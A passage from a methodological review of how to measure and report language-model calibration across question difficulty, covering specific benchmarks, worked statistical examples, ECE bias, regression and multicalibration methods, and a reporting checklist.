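The high ECE values are good evidence of miscalibration, but CalScore depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 30 percent confident and 30 percent accurate after an early clue, and 90 percent on both after the last one. If $r$ maps −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, its unweighted error is 0.56 on the early clue and 0.14 on the last. Sung and colleagues take the higher scores with human weighting as a sign of errors that other measures miss. But the weighting emphasises early clues, where accuracy is lowest, so it would also raise this calibrated model's score.

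The competitions are also hard to interpret as tests of calibration. A correct interruption earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5, so interrupting gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above one third, even without a rival. A calibrated player would therefore interrupt at 40 percent confidence and be wrong 60 percent of the time. GPT-4's many early mistakes may come from overconfidence or just from a low confidence threshold for interrupting, which the researchers had set using an earlier competition.

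A separate survey of fifteen players avoids part of this problem. Players were more likely than the models to interrupt when their guess was right, and usually less likely to interrupt when it was wrong. Changing the models' threshold would raise or lower both rates together, so it couldn't bring both closer to the players' rates. The players seem to have been better than the models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is a difference in resolution rather than calibration.

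Later clues add information, but they also mention more famous things, so familiarity rises as difficulty falls. Michael and colleagues make the related objection that, in this kind of design, nobody knows how much each piece of context changes the difficulty. The question writers could also see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked. They had to keep it wrong until at least the second-last sentence, and the instructions encouraged clues that produced confident wrong guesses. As a result, the early, harder part of every question is built to produce overconfidence, at least in models that share GPT-3.5's mistakes.

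### Longer chains of reasoning

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates puzzles in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions. For example, the first facts might be that Atools roll and that a Kitylu is a kind of Atool, which suggests that a Kitylu rolls. The next fact might be that Kitylus are an exception. After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown. A program works out the correct answer, and the invented names prevent models from relying on knowledge of real objects.

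The researchers produced 900 conversations, half easy and half hard, with 18,390 scored questions in total. They tested nine models on them, one in two modes. In one type of puzzle, the easy version has chains of 5 to 10 properties and the hard version has chains of 10 to 20. The hard version also has more objects and more irrelevant facts, so comparing the two versions can't show which of these changes affected accuracy. On puzzles with branching categories, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 97 percent on the easy version to 80 percent on the hard version, and that of Llama 3.1 (70B) fell from 73 to 36 percent.

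To study confidence, Sadhu and colleagues measured how many links separated a new fact from the conclusion it affected. On hard branching puzzles, Brier scores were 0.05 to 0.16 higher for distances of more than two links than for shorter distances in six of the nine model versions. The scores were almost unchanged for one version and lower for the other two. They describe a rising score as worsening calibration.

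A fall in accuracy could produce the same rise in Brier score. Gemma 4 (31B), an open model from Google, had the largest increase, from about 0.044 to 0.201. A model whose confidence and accuracy are both 95 percent at short distances and both 72 percent at long ones is perfectly calibrated at each distance, but its Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.202. If the score also counts the probabilities of the two answers the model didn't choose, a fall in both confidence and accuracy from 98 to 89 percent would be enough. Drops of this size are plausible, since Gemma's accuracy on facts that should have had no effect was 98 percent in the easy puzzles and 85 percent in the hard ones.

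Their other measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, has the same weakness. It fell by 4 to 7 points per extra link for the five models with a clear decline. In the example just given, it falls from 90 to 56 percent on average, assuming the model splits the rest of its probability evenly between the other two answers. A calibrated model should become less sure as it becomes less accurate.

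The published scores don't establish that calibration worsens with distance. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, was poorly calibrated at short distances on hard puzzles, but its score improved at longer distances. Its Brier score at short distances was 0.715, while a calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, or 0.67 if the score covers all three answers. GPT-5.1's score also improved with distance, by 0.17, and it assigned slightly more probability to the correct answer as distance grew, so more links may not have made the task harder for it. A researcher could settle the question by using the public data to compare each model's confidence in its own answer with its accuracy at each distance.

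### Puzzles and sums of growing size

Other studies increase the size of a problem. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list every solution to timetabling puzzles, and every subset of a group of numbers that adds up to a target. The timetabling puzzles had ten levels of complexity and the number puzzles had seven, with 100 puzzles at each level. As complexity rose, models that reasoned briefly stayed highly confident while the share of solutions they found dropped sharply. Models that reasoned at length became less confident.

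The result depends on what the confidence refers to. Guan and colleagues compared it with the share of all solutions that the model found. With long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found 21 percent of the correct subsets and had a calibration error of 68 points, which implies a mean confidence of about 90 percent if it was overconfident throughout. But 86 percent of the subsets it listed were correct, so if its confidence referred to whether the listed answers were right, the gap was about 4 points. On timetables, where 55 percent of its listed answers were correct, it would still have been overconfident by about 32 points.

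Arithmetic has a more natural scale of difficulty. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of its answer in any order, on sums at four levels of difficulty. The probability the model gave to its answer fell from about 0.99 for simple addition to about 0.55 for the most complex nested sums. This shows that its confidence responds to difficulty. Whether 0.55 is too high depends on what fraction of the most complex sums it got right.

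Accuracy may also fall too suddenly to give a study intermediate levels of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy declined gradually at first, then collapsed to almost zero beyond a size that differed between models. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but less near the collapse, which is another reason not to use answer length as a proxy for difficulty. A calibration study needs several sizes in the range where accuracy declines gradually, so researchers should run a small pilot for each model before choosing the sizes.

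Sometimes a change makes questions easier but lowers measured confidence. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama 3.1 (70B) was more accurate on questions with more correct answers, but most methods of measuring confidence gave lower values. Models divide their probability among acceptable answers, so researchers who vary the number of correct answers could mistake this effect for a change in calibration.

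### Choosing what to change

The main advantage of these designs is that they can support a causal claim. If two sets of questions differ only in the size of the range or the length of the chain, that difference must have caused any change in the gap. The claim fails if several things change together, as in DERELAB's hard puzzles, so a generator should vary one thing at a time.

Generators also make it easy to repeat a study with new questions. Sadhu and colleagues drew 20 fresh sets of easy puzzles, and most models' accuracy barely changed from one set to the next. They also swapped the invented names for real ones, such as "mandolin", while keeping each puzzle's structure the same. This made little consistent difference on two types of puzzle, but on branching puzzles all seven models tested became more accurate, by 2 to 24 points. A 24-point change suggests that familiarity can matter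 even when the logic is identical, although Sadhu and colleagues play this down. A calibration study could use the same swap to fill every cell of a crossed design.

The drawback is narrow coverage. A slope from LifeEval describes how models respond to a stated range in questions about lifespans, and the law school puzzles show that it may be a poor guide to other tasks. A researcher who wants a general conclusion needs several generators with different sources of difficulty, such as chance, missing facts and long reasoning, and should expect their results to disagree.

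Models may also learn to base their confidence only on the width of the range. A model that always said 10 percent for a 1-year range and 92 percent for a 20-year range would have almost no gap between confidence and accuracy on those LifeEval questions, without estimating anything about the person described. Developers could easily train a model to do this, because the questions are simple to generate. One check is to hold the range at 5 years and vary only the person's age. Predicting age at death to within 5 years is much easier for someone who has reached 95 than for someone who has reached 25, but a model that responds only to the range would give the same confidence for both.

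## Analysing and reporting calibration by difficulty

Analysing calibration by difficulty starts with choosing a difficulty measure. Every measure has a weakness, and the table compares them.

| Measure | Needs an answer key? | Independent of the focal model? | Cost | Stays fixed as models improve? | What it confuses with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's solve rate | Yes | Yes | High, unless an exam board has the results | Yes | Obscurity, faulty keys |
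| Other models' solve rate or IRT difficulty | Yes | Yes, without the focal model's relatives | Moderate: dozens of models | No | Obscurity, ambiguity, faulty keys |
| Time people need | Only if measured, not if estimated | Yes | High if measured | Yes | Amount of work |
| Expert rating or school level | No | Yes | Low if the labels exist | Yes | When a topic is taught |
| Rubric applied by a model | No | Yes, if another model applies it | Low | Yes, if the labelling model stays the same | The labelling model's habits |
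| Disagreement between other models | No | Yes, without relatives | Moderate | No | Ambiguity; shared mistakes look easy |
| Focal model's entropy, answer length or self-rating | No | No | Low | No | The model's own confidence |
| A setting in generated questions | Yes, but the generator supplies it | Yes | Low once built | Yes | Anything else that changes with the setting |

For questions with known answers, other models' solve rates usually give the most information for the money. Existing labels are cheaper but are often weak measures of difficulty. *New Report*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond with difficulty estimated from 22 language models and finds only a weak relationship. NIST adds that the labels may not be accurate even for people.

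### An invented study

Suppose a researcher draws 1,200 four-option questions by a single rule and sorts them into three strata of 400 by held-out difficulty, estimated from 40 models unrelated to the focal model. To keep the arithmetic simple, the focal model's stated confidence is always either 60 or 90 percent.

| Stratum | Answers at 90% | Of which right | Answers at 60% | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
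| Easy | 300 | 288 (96%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Medium | 200 | 172 (86%) | 200 | 136 (68%) |
| Hard | 100 | 80 (80%) | 300 | 144 (48%) |
| All | 600 | 540 (90%) | 600 | 360 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all the questions, but the results differ when she calculates three scores for each stratum: the signed gap, ECE and a ranking score. The ranking score, usually called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

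| Stratum | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap, with 95% interval | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 92% | −9.5 ± 2.6 points | 9.5 points | 0.70 |
| Medium | 75% | 77% | −2.0 ± 4.1 points | 6.0 points | 0.63 |
| Hard | 67.5% | 56% | +11.5 ± 4.7 points | 11.5 points | 0.62 |
| All | 75% | 75% | 0 ± 2.3 points | 0 | 0.70 |

The gap rises by 21 ± 5 points from easy to hard questions. ECE rises by only 2 points because it ignores whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. In the medium stratum, the model is 4 points overconfident at 90 percent confidence and 8 points underconfident at 60 percent. These errors mostly cancel in the gap, but ECE counts both.

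The ranking score and the calibration gap measure different things. Replacing "90" with 80 and "60" with 48 in the hard stratum would eliminate the gap but leave the ranking score at 0.62. *Confidence Comes from Experience* likewise notes that its own test with difficulty held constant measures ranking and doesn't capture any improvement in calibration. The pooled ranking score of 0.70 also overstates how well the model ranks its answers to the harder questions, because it reflects the model's lower confidence in the hard stratum as a whole.

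Confidence can still help predict correctness among questions of similar difficulty. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with two visual tasks, using stimulus strength as the measure of difficulty. When the task was to compare contrast, a one-unit rise in confidence roughly doubled the odds of a right answer among stimuli of similar strength. When the task was to sort shapes, it raised the odds by only 23 percent. For shapes, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness better (ranking score 0.91) than confidence did (0.82).

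To report a single headline number, a study should average the results across strata with equal weight and show the separate results beside it. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* averages its six subject areas this way, so that easy areas can't mask poor calibration in hard ones. Even this average can mislead if the gaps are signed, because positive and negative gaps cancel, as they do in the invented study, where the average is zero.

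### How many questions each stratum needs

ECE is too high in small samples, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as errors whichever way they go. For a perfectly calibrated group of $n$ answers with confidence $p$, the expected absolute error is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated and answers with 50 percent confidence, the expected absolute gap between its confidence and its measured accuracy is 0.08 with 25 questions and 0.02 with 400. Averaging over more bins of the same size doesn't reduce this gap. A stratum of 250 answers in ten bins of 25, all with confidence near one half, still has an expected ECE of about 0.08.

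In the invented study, a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an expected ECE of about 2 points in every stratum, so most of the measured ECE reflects miscalibration rather than sampling noise. With only 40 hard questions, that model's expected ECE in the hard stratum would be 7 points. Hard questions are often scarce, so a study can easily find that ECE gets worse with difficulty when only the sample size has changed. Even with equal samples, a calibrated model's expected ECE is slightly higher on harder questions, because its confidence moves closer to 50 percent, where the outcome variance $p(1-p)$ is largest.

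Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width, and two alternative estimators did better than ordinary ECE. One subtracts an estimate of the bias, and the other uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The simulations imitated image classifiers, but the cause of the bias isn't specific to them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of ECE, that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

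The signed gap doesn't have this problem, because chance errors in the two directions cancel on average. It still needs a large sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Two strata contain different questions, so their variances simply add, and the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2} .$$

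Here $\delta$ is the difference in gap, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of confidence minus correctness within a stratum. The two constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If both variances are 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 392 questions in each stratum. That variance is typical when accuracy is near one half and confidence is a poor predictor of which answers are right. With the variances in the invented easy and hard strata, 0.07 and 0.23, about 235 questions in each would be enough. Planning for 400 is safer because the variances aren't known in advance.

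These figures assume independent questions. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. At that ratio, a stratum of 400 questions would contain about as much information as 43 independent questions.

Asking the same question several times helps less than adding questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats help more when a model's results on the same question are less consistent. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. The models' results on each question were less consistent for the task about logical fallacies than for the task about tables,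 so repeats would help more on the logical fallacies task.

Studies with many models also need to correct for the number of comparisons. If 20 models have no real change, a test at the 5 percent level will on average show a decline or an improvement in one of them. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that makes this correction, calculates sample sizes and handles clustered questions. It reads a table with one row per answer. If the score in each row is confidence minus correctness, it should give confidence intervals for the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

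### What guessing does to the scores

Random guessing gives a floor of 25 percent accuracy on four-option questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes a guessing floor in its model of benchmark scores, using three-parameter IRT. A rough correction assumes that a language model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, so its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. The invented model's 56 percent accuracy on hard questions then means that it answers 41 percent correctly without guessing and guesses another 15 percent correctly.

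Format therefore affects the gap. If the same hard questions had no options and the model's confidence didn't change, accuracy would be 41 percent and the gap would be +26 points instead of +11.5. On the easy questions, lucky guesses add less than 3 points to accuracy. A study with open questions in its easy stratum and multiple-choice questions in its hard stratum would hide part of a decline, and the opposite arrangement would exaggerate it. It is best to use one format throughout.

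Lucky guesses also limit the ranking score. Suppose a model guesses on some questions and answers all the others correctly. If it gives 25 percent confidence to its guesses, a quarter of which are right, and 100 percent to its other answers, it is perfectly calibrated. But its correct guesses have the same confidence as its wrong ones, so its ranking score would be 0.99 in the easy stratum and 0.87 in the hard one. A modest fall in the ranking score with difficulty is therefore normal on multiple-choice tests.

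Studies also need a rule for scoring refusals. *ConfidenceBench* gives a refusal or an unreadable reply a random answer and 25 percent confidence. This is sensible because dropping these replies would favour models that refuse mostly on difficult questions. But each reply scored this way adds an expected gap of zero. If 100 of the 400 hard answers in the invented study were refusals scored this way, the other 300 would need an average gap of about +15 points to produce the overall gap of +11.5. A report should give the number of refusals in each stratum and the gap without them.

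### A regression with all the explanations in it

Strata are easy to read, but they throw away differences within each group. Michael and colleagues argue for a continuous measure of difficulty for this reason. A regression can use one, and can include the competing explanations at the same time. For question $i$ and model $j$,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y_{ij}=1) = m_j + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(p_{ij}) + \beta_2 d_i + \beta_3 f_i + \beta_4 a_i + u_i ,$$

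where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln[x/(1-x)]$, $p$ is confidence, $d$ is held-out difficulty, $f$ is familiarity and $a$ is 1 if an audit of the questions found more than one reasonable reading. The researcher centres $d$ and $f$ on their averages.

| Term | Meaning | Value under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| $m_j$ | Whether model $j$ is right more often (positive) or less often (negative) than its confidence implies when it says 50% on an average question | 0 |
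| $\beta_1$ | How fast accuracy rises with confidence; below 1, the model's confidence is too extreme | 1 |
| $\beta_2$ | Change in the log odds of being right per unit of difficulty, at equal confidence, familiarity and ambiguity | 0 |
| $\beta_3$ | The same for familiarity; positive if the model is more overconfident about obscure things | 0 |
| $\beta_4$ | The same for ambiguity; negative if the model is more overconfident on ambiguous questions | 0 |
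| $u_i$ | Whatever else makes question $i$ easier or harder for all the models | 0 |

In the invented study, a regression on confidence alone gives $\beta_1 = 1$ and an intercept of 0, which is perfect calibration. When difficulty is added, coded −1, 0 and 1 for the three strata, $\beta_1$ falls to 0.76 and $\beta_2$ is −0.80, with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.20. At the same stated confidence, each step up in difficulty multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.45. At 90 percent confidence, the fitted accuracies are 95, 89 and 78 percent, from the easiest stratum to the hardest.

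A negative $\beta_2$ means that the difficulty score contains information about the answers that is not reflected in the model's confidence. As in Dorst's argument, that alone doesn't make the model irrational.

If the researcher now adds familiarity and ambiguity to the regression and $\beta_2$ shrinks to −0.50, part of the decline came from hard questions being more obscure or less clear. The regression can separate these explanations only if the data include obscure easy questions and familiar hard ones, as a crossed design ensures. Without them, the estimate depends on assuming that the effects are linear and additive.

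*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains how to treat the last kind of term. It treats question effects as random draws, because researchers want conclusions about all the questions they might have asked, and models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them on purpose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also recommends regressions of this type, known as generalized linear mixed models. According to NIST's summary of the work, these regressions gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower margins of error, but required more assumptions.

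A confidence of 0 or 100 percent has an infinite logit, so the researcher has to replace it with something like 1 or 99 percent, and should check that the results don't depend on that choice. Estimating question effects requires several models or repeated answers. Including these effects also makes the coefficients describe a single question rather than an average over questions, which moves them further from zero, so a calibrated model can have a $\beta_1$ above 1. To assess calibration, it is simpler to leave out $u_i$ and cluster the standard errors by question. If the study covers several models, $\beta_2$ should differ by model, since a single value would average a model that adjusts well with one that doesn't adjust at all.

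### Multicalibration

The invented model is calibrated overall and miscalibrated in every stratum. Multicalibration is the formal demand that rules this out. It requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, define the error for a group $g$ as

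$$K(g) = \sum_v P(\text{confidence}=v \mid g)\,\bigl(v - \text{accuracy at } v \text{ in } g\bigr)^2$$

and require $K(g) \le \alpha/\mu(g)$ for every group, where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all answers and $\alpha$ is a tolerance. With $\alpha = 0.001$, each of the invented strata may have an error of up to 0.003. The actual errors are 0.013, 0.004 and 0.013 from easy to hard, so all three fail.

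Dividing by $\mu(g)$ allows larger errors in rarer groups. With the same $\alpha$, a stratum containing 1 percent of the answers could have an error of 0.1, or a typical miss of 32 points. The hardest questions are often the rarest, so a study of difficulty should set the same limit for every stratum instead.

The definition comes with a correction algorithm. It finds the combination of group and confidence level where the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by that combination's share of all answers, is largest. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group passes. In the invented study, it would first change the confidence of the 300 hard answers at 60 percent to 48 percent, which lowers the overall Brier score by 0.0036. It would then raise the easy answers at 60 percent to 80 percent. If the strata don't overlap, the correction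 is a simple table lookup, but the method also handles overlapping groups, such as strata of difficulty and strata of familiarity. Applying the correction to a new question requires knowing the question's stratum.

Fedorova and colleagues give an example of how a short list of groups can hide differences in accuracy within a group. They used a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right, and had already corrected its confidence by topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted 70 to 80 percent chance of being right, mean confidence was 76.1 percent and accuracy was 74.7 percent. But accuracy was 50.0 percent when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6 percent otherwise, at almost the same confidence. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four benchmarks. Calibration error by topic stayed about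 the same, so the gain came from better separating right answers from wrong ones within topics.

A model that is well calibrated in each of three difficulty strata may still be badly calibrated on a narrower group, such as hard chemistry questions. Any list of groups will leave some out, and each group added needs a few hundred questions of its own.

### Latent Confidence Alignment Error

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a score that builds difficulty into the measurement of confidence itself. Latent Confidence Alignment Error (LCAE) compares a model's stated chance of error with the chance implied by the Rasch model, instead of with right and wrong answers. If $e_q$ is the Rasch chance of error on question $q$ and $\hat c_q$ is the stated one, then over $Q$ questions

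$$\text{LCAE} = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \bigl[e_q \ln \hat c_q + (1-e_q)\ln(1-\hat c_q)\bigr] .$$

Lower values are better. The Rasch estimates came from the 20 models, five prompts and 100 medical questions mentioned earlier. The researchers then showed each model a question with its own first answer and asked how likely that answer was to be wrong. They repeated this with a difficulty signal (the Rasch-estimated chance of error on that question, averaged across the models), with an instruction to choose between a quick answer and structured reflection, and with the signal and instruction together.

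| Model | No help | Difficulty signal | Reflection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.73 | 2.67 | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.13 | 1.59 | 5.87 | 1.72 |

The difficulty signal lowered LCAE by an average of 0.67 across all 20 models, and combining it with reflection lowered LCAE by an average of 0.83. Reflection alone had no clear effect. None of the changes detectably affected the models' ability. Chen and colleagues also point out that capable models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differ greatly in LCAE.

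An advantage of the score is that luck on a single question barely affects it. But the focal model's reference depends partly on its own answers, which are among those used to estimate both its ability and the questions' difficulty. The effect on difficulty is probably small, since each model supplied only five of the 100 rows, and leaving out the focal model's rows would remove it. Removing the effect on ability is harder and would require the model's answers to other questions.

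A bigger problem is that the lowest possible score isn't zero. Suppose the Rasch chances of error in the invented study were 8 percent for every easy question and 44 percent for every hard one. A model that stated exactly those chances would score 0.28 on the easy stratum and 0.69 on the hard one. A plot of LCAE by difficulty would therefore make a perfect model appear to get worse as questions got harder. A model that wrongly said 20 percent on every easy question would score 0.33 on them, far better than the perfect model's score on the hard questions. Subtracting the lowest possible score from each result would solve this and give the KL divergence, which ProbabilityBench uses.

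LCAE also penalises a model for justified confidence when its ability score predicts a higher chance of error. If the Rasch chance of error is 50 percent but the model has good grounds for confidence in this particular answer, stating a 1 percent chance of error gives a penalty of 2.3, while stating 50 percent gives 0.69. Extreme statements also dominate the average. A model with a 25 percent chance of error on every question would score only about 1.2 if it always stated 1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 4.13 therefore implies many statements at or extremely near 0 or 100 percent, and its exact value must depend on how the calculation handles them.

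The result on the difficulty signal is less surprising than it looks, because the signal and the reference come from the same Rasch estimates and differ mainly by the model's own ability. The signal therefore gives the model most of what it needs to match the reference value that LCAE scores it against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using the same models for both may introduce bias. Comparing the models' stated confidence with whether their answers were correct would show whether the signal also improved ordinary calibration.

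### Beyond the questions that anyone can check

An unsolved problem has no solve rate, so its difficulty has to be measured with expert ratings, estimated times, rubrics or the proxies that need no answer key. Bao and colleagues tested several of these proxies against difficulty scores that came from answer keys, so their results don't show how well the proxies would rank unsolved problems by difficulty.

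Extrapolating a calibration result to problems nobody can check requires two assumptions. The first is that the trend continues beyond the hardest questions in the study. The second is that, at equal confidence and equal measured difficulty, a model is right as often on these problems as on problems someone can check.

Researchers can test the first assumption by hiding the hardest stratum they can check, predicting its gap from the other strata, and comparing the prediction with the actual gap. In the invented study, the gap rises from −9.5 points on easy questions to −2.0 on medium ones, so a straight line predicts +5.5 on hard ones. The actual gap is +11.5. The forecast looks too optimistic, but its 95 percent interval, −3 to +14 points, includes the actual gap. The interval is wide because extrapolation doubles any error in the medium stratum. So 400 questions per stratum are enough to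 measure the gap but not to test a forecast of it. More strata and more questions would help, and researchers should write down the forecasting rule before they look at the hidden results.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on school science questions. They let the small model Qwen3-4B answer only when its uncertainty was below a threshold, which they set on easy questions to keep errors under 10 percent and then applied to hard questions. When they defined "hard" by Qwen's own uncertainty, the error rate was zero because the threshold rejected every hard question. When they defined it by another model's uncertainty, Qwen answered some of the hard questions and got 23.3 percent of those wrong. A hidden-stratum test is therefore uninformative if difficulty is measured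 by the focal model's own confidence.

The test should also sort questions by a difficulty measure that will be available for the unsolved problems. If a forecast works when questions are stratified by other models' solve rates, that doesn't show it will work for problems that have only expert ratings. In the invented study, the researcher would have to collect expert ratings for the 1,200 questions and repeat the whole analysis with them.

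Hiding a stratum can't test the second assumption, because every question in it is checkable. Researchers can partly test the assumption by recording models' answers and confidence on problems that are open today, along with expert ratings of difficulty, and scoring the answers as solutions appear. The problems solved first will probably be the easier ones, so this record will provide the least evidence about the problems that stay open longest.

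### A reporting checklist

- The difficulty measure, the people or models behind it, and whether any scored answers went into it
- How the researchers chose the questions, including any filter, and how many are in each stratum
- The prompt for confidence, the answer format, and the number of refusals in each stratum
- Confidence, accuracy and signed gap for each stratum, with intervals that allow for related questions
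- ECE with its binning rule, next to the value expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences
- The ranking score for each stratum
- The effect of difficulty with and without familiarity and ambiguity in the regression
- The estimated share of faulty answer keys in each stratum
- For any claim about harder or unsolved problems, a forecast for a hidden stratum and its error
- A public table with one row per answer, giving the question, model, confidence, correctness and difficulty score
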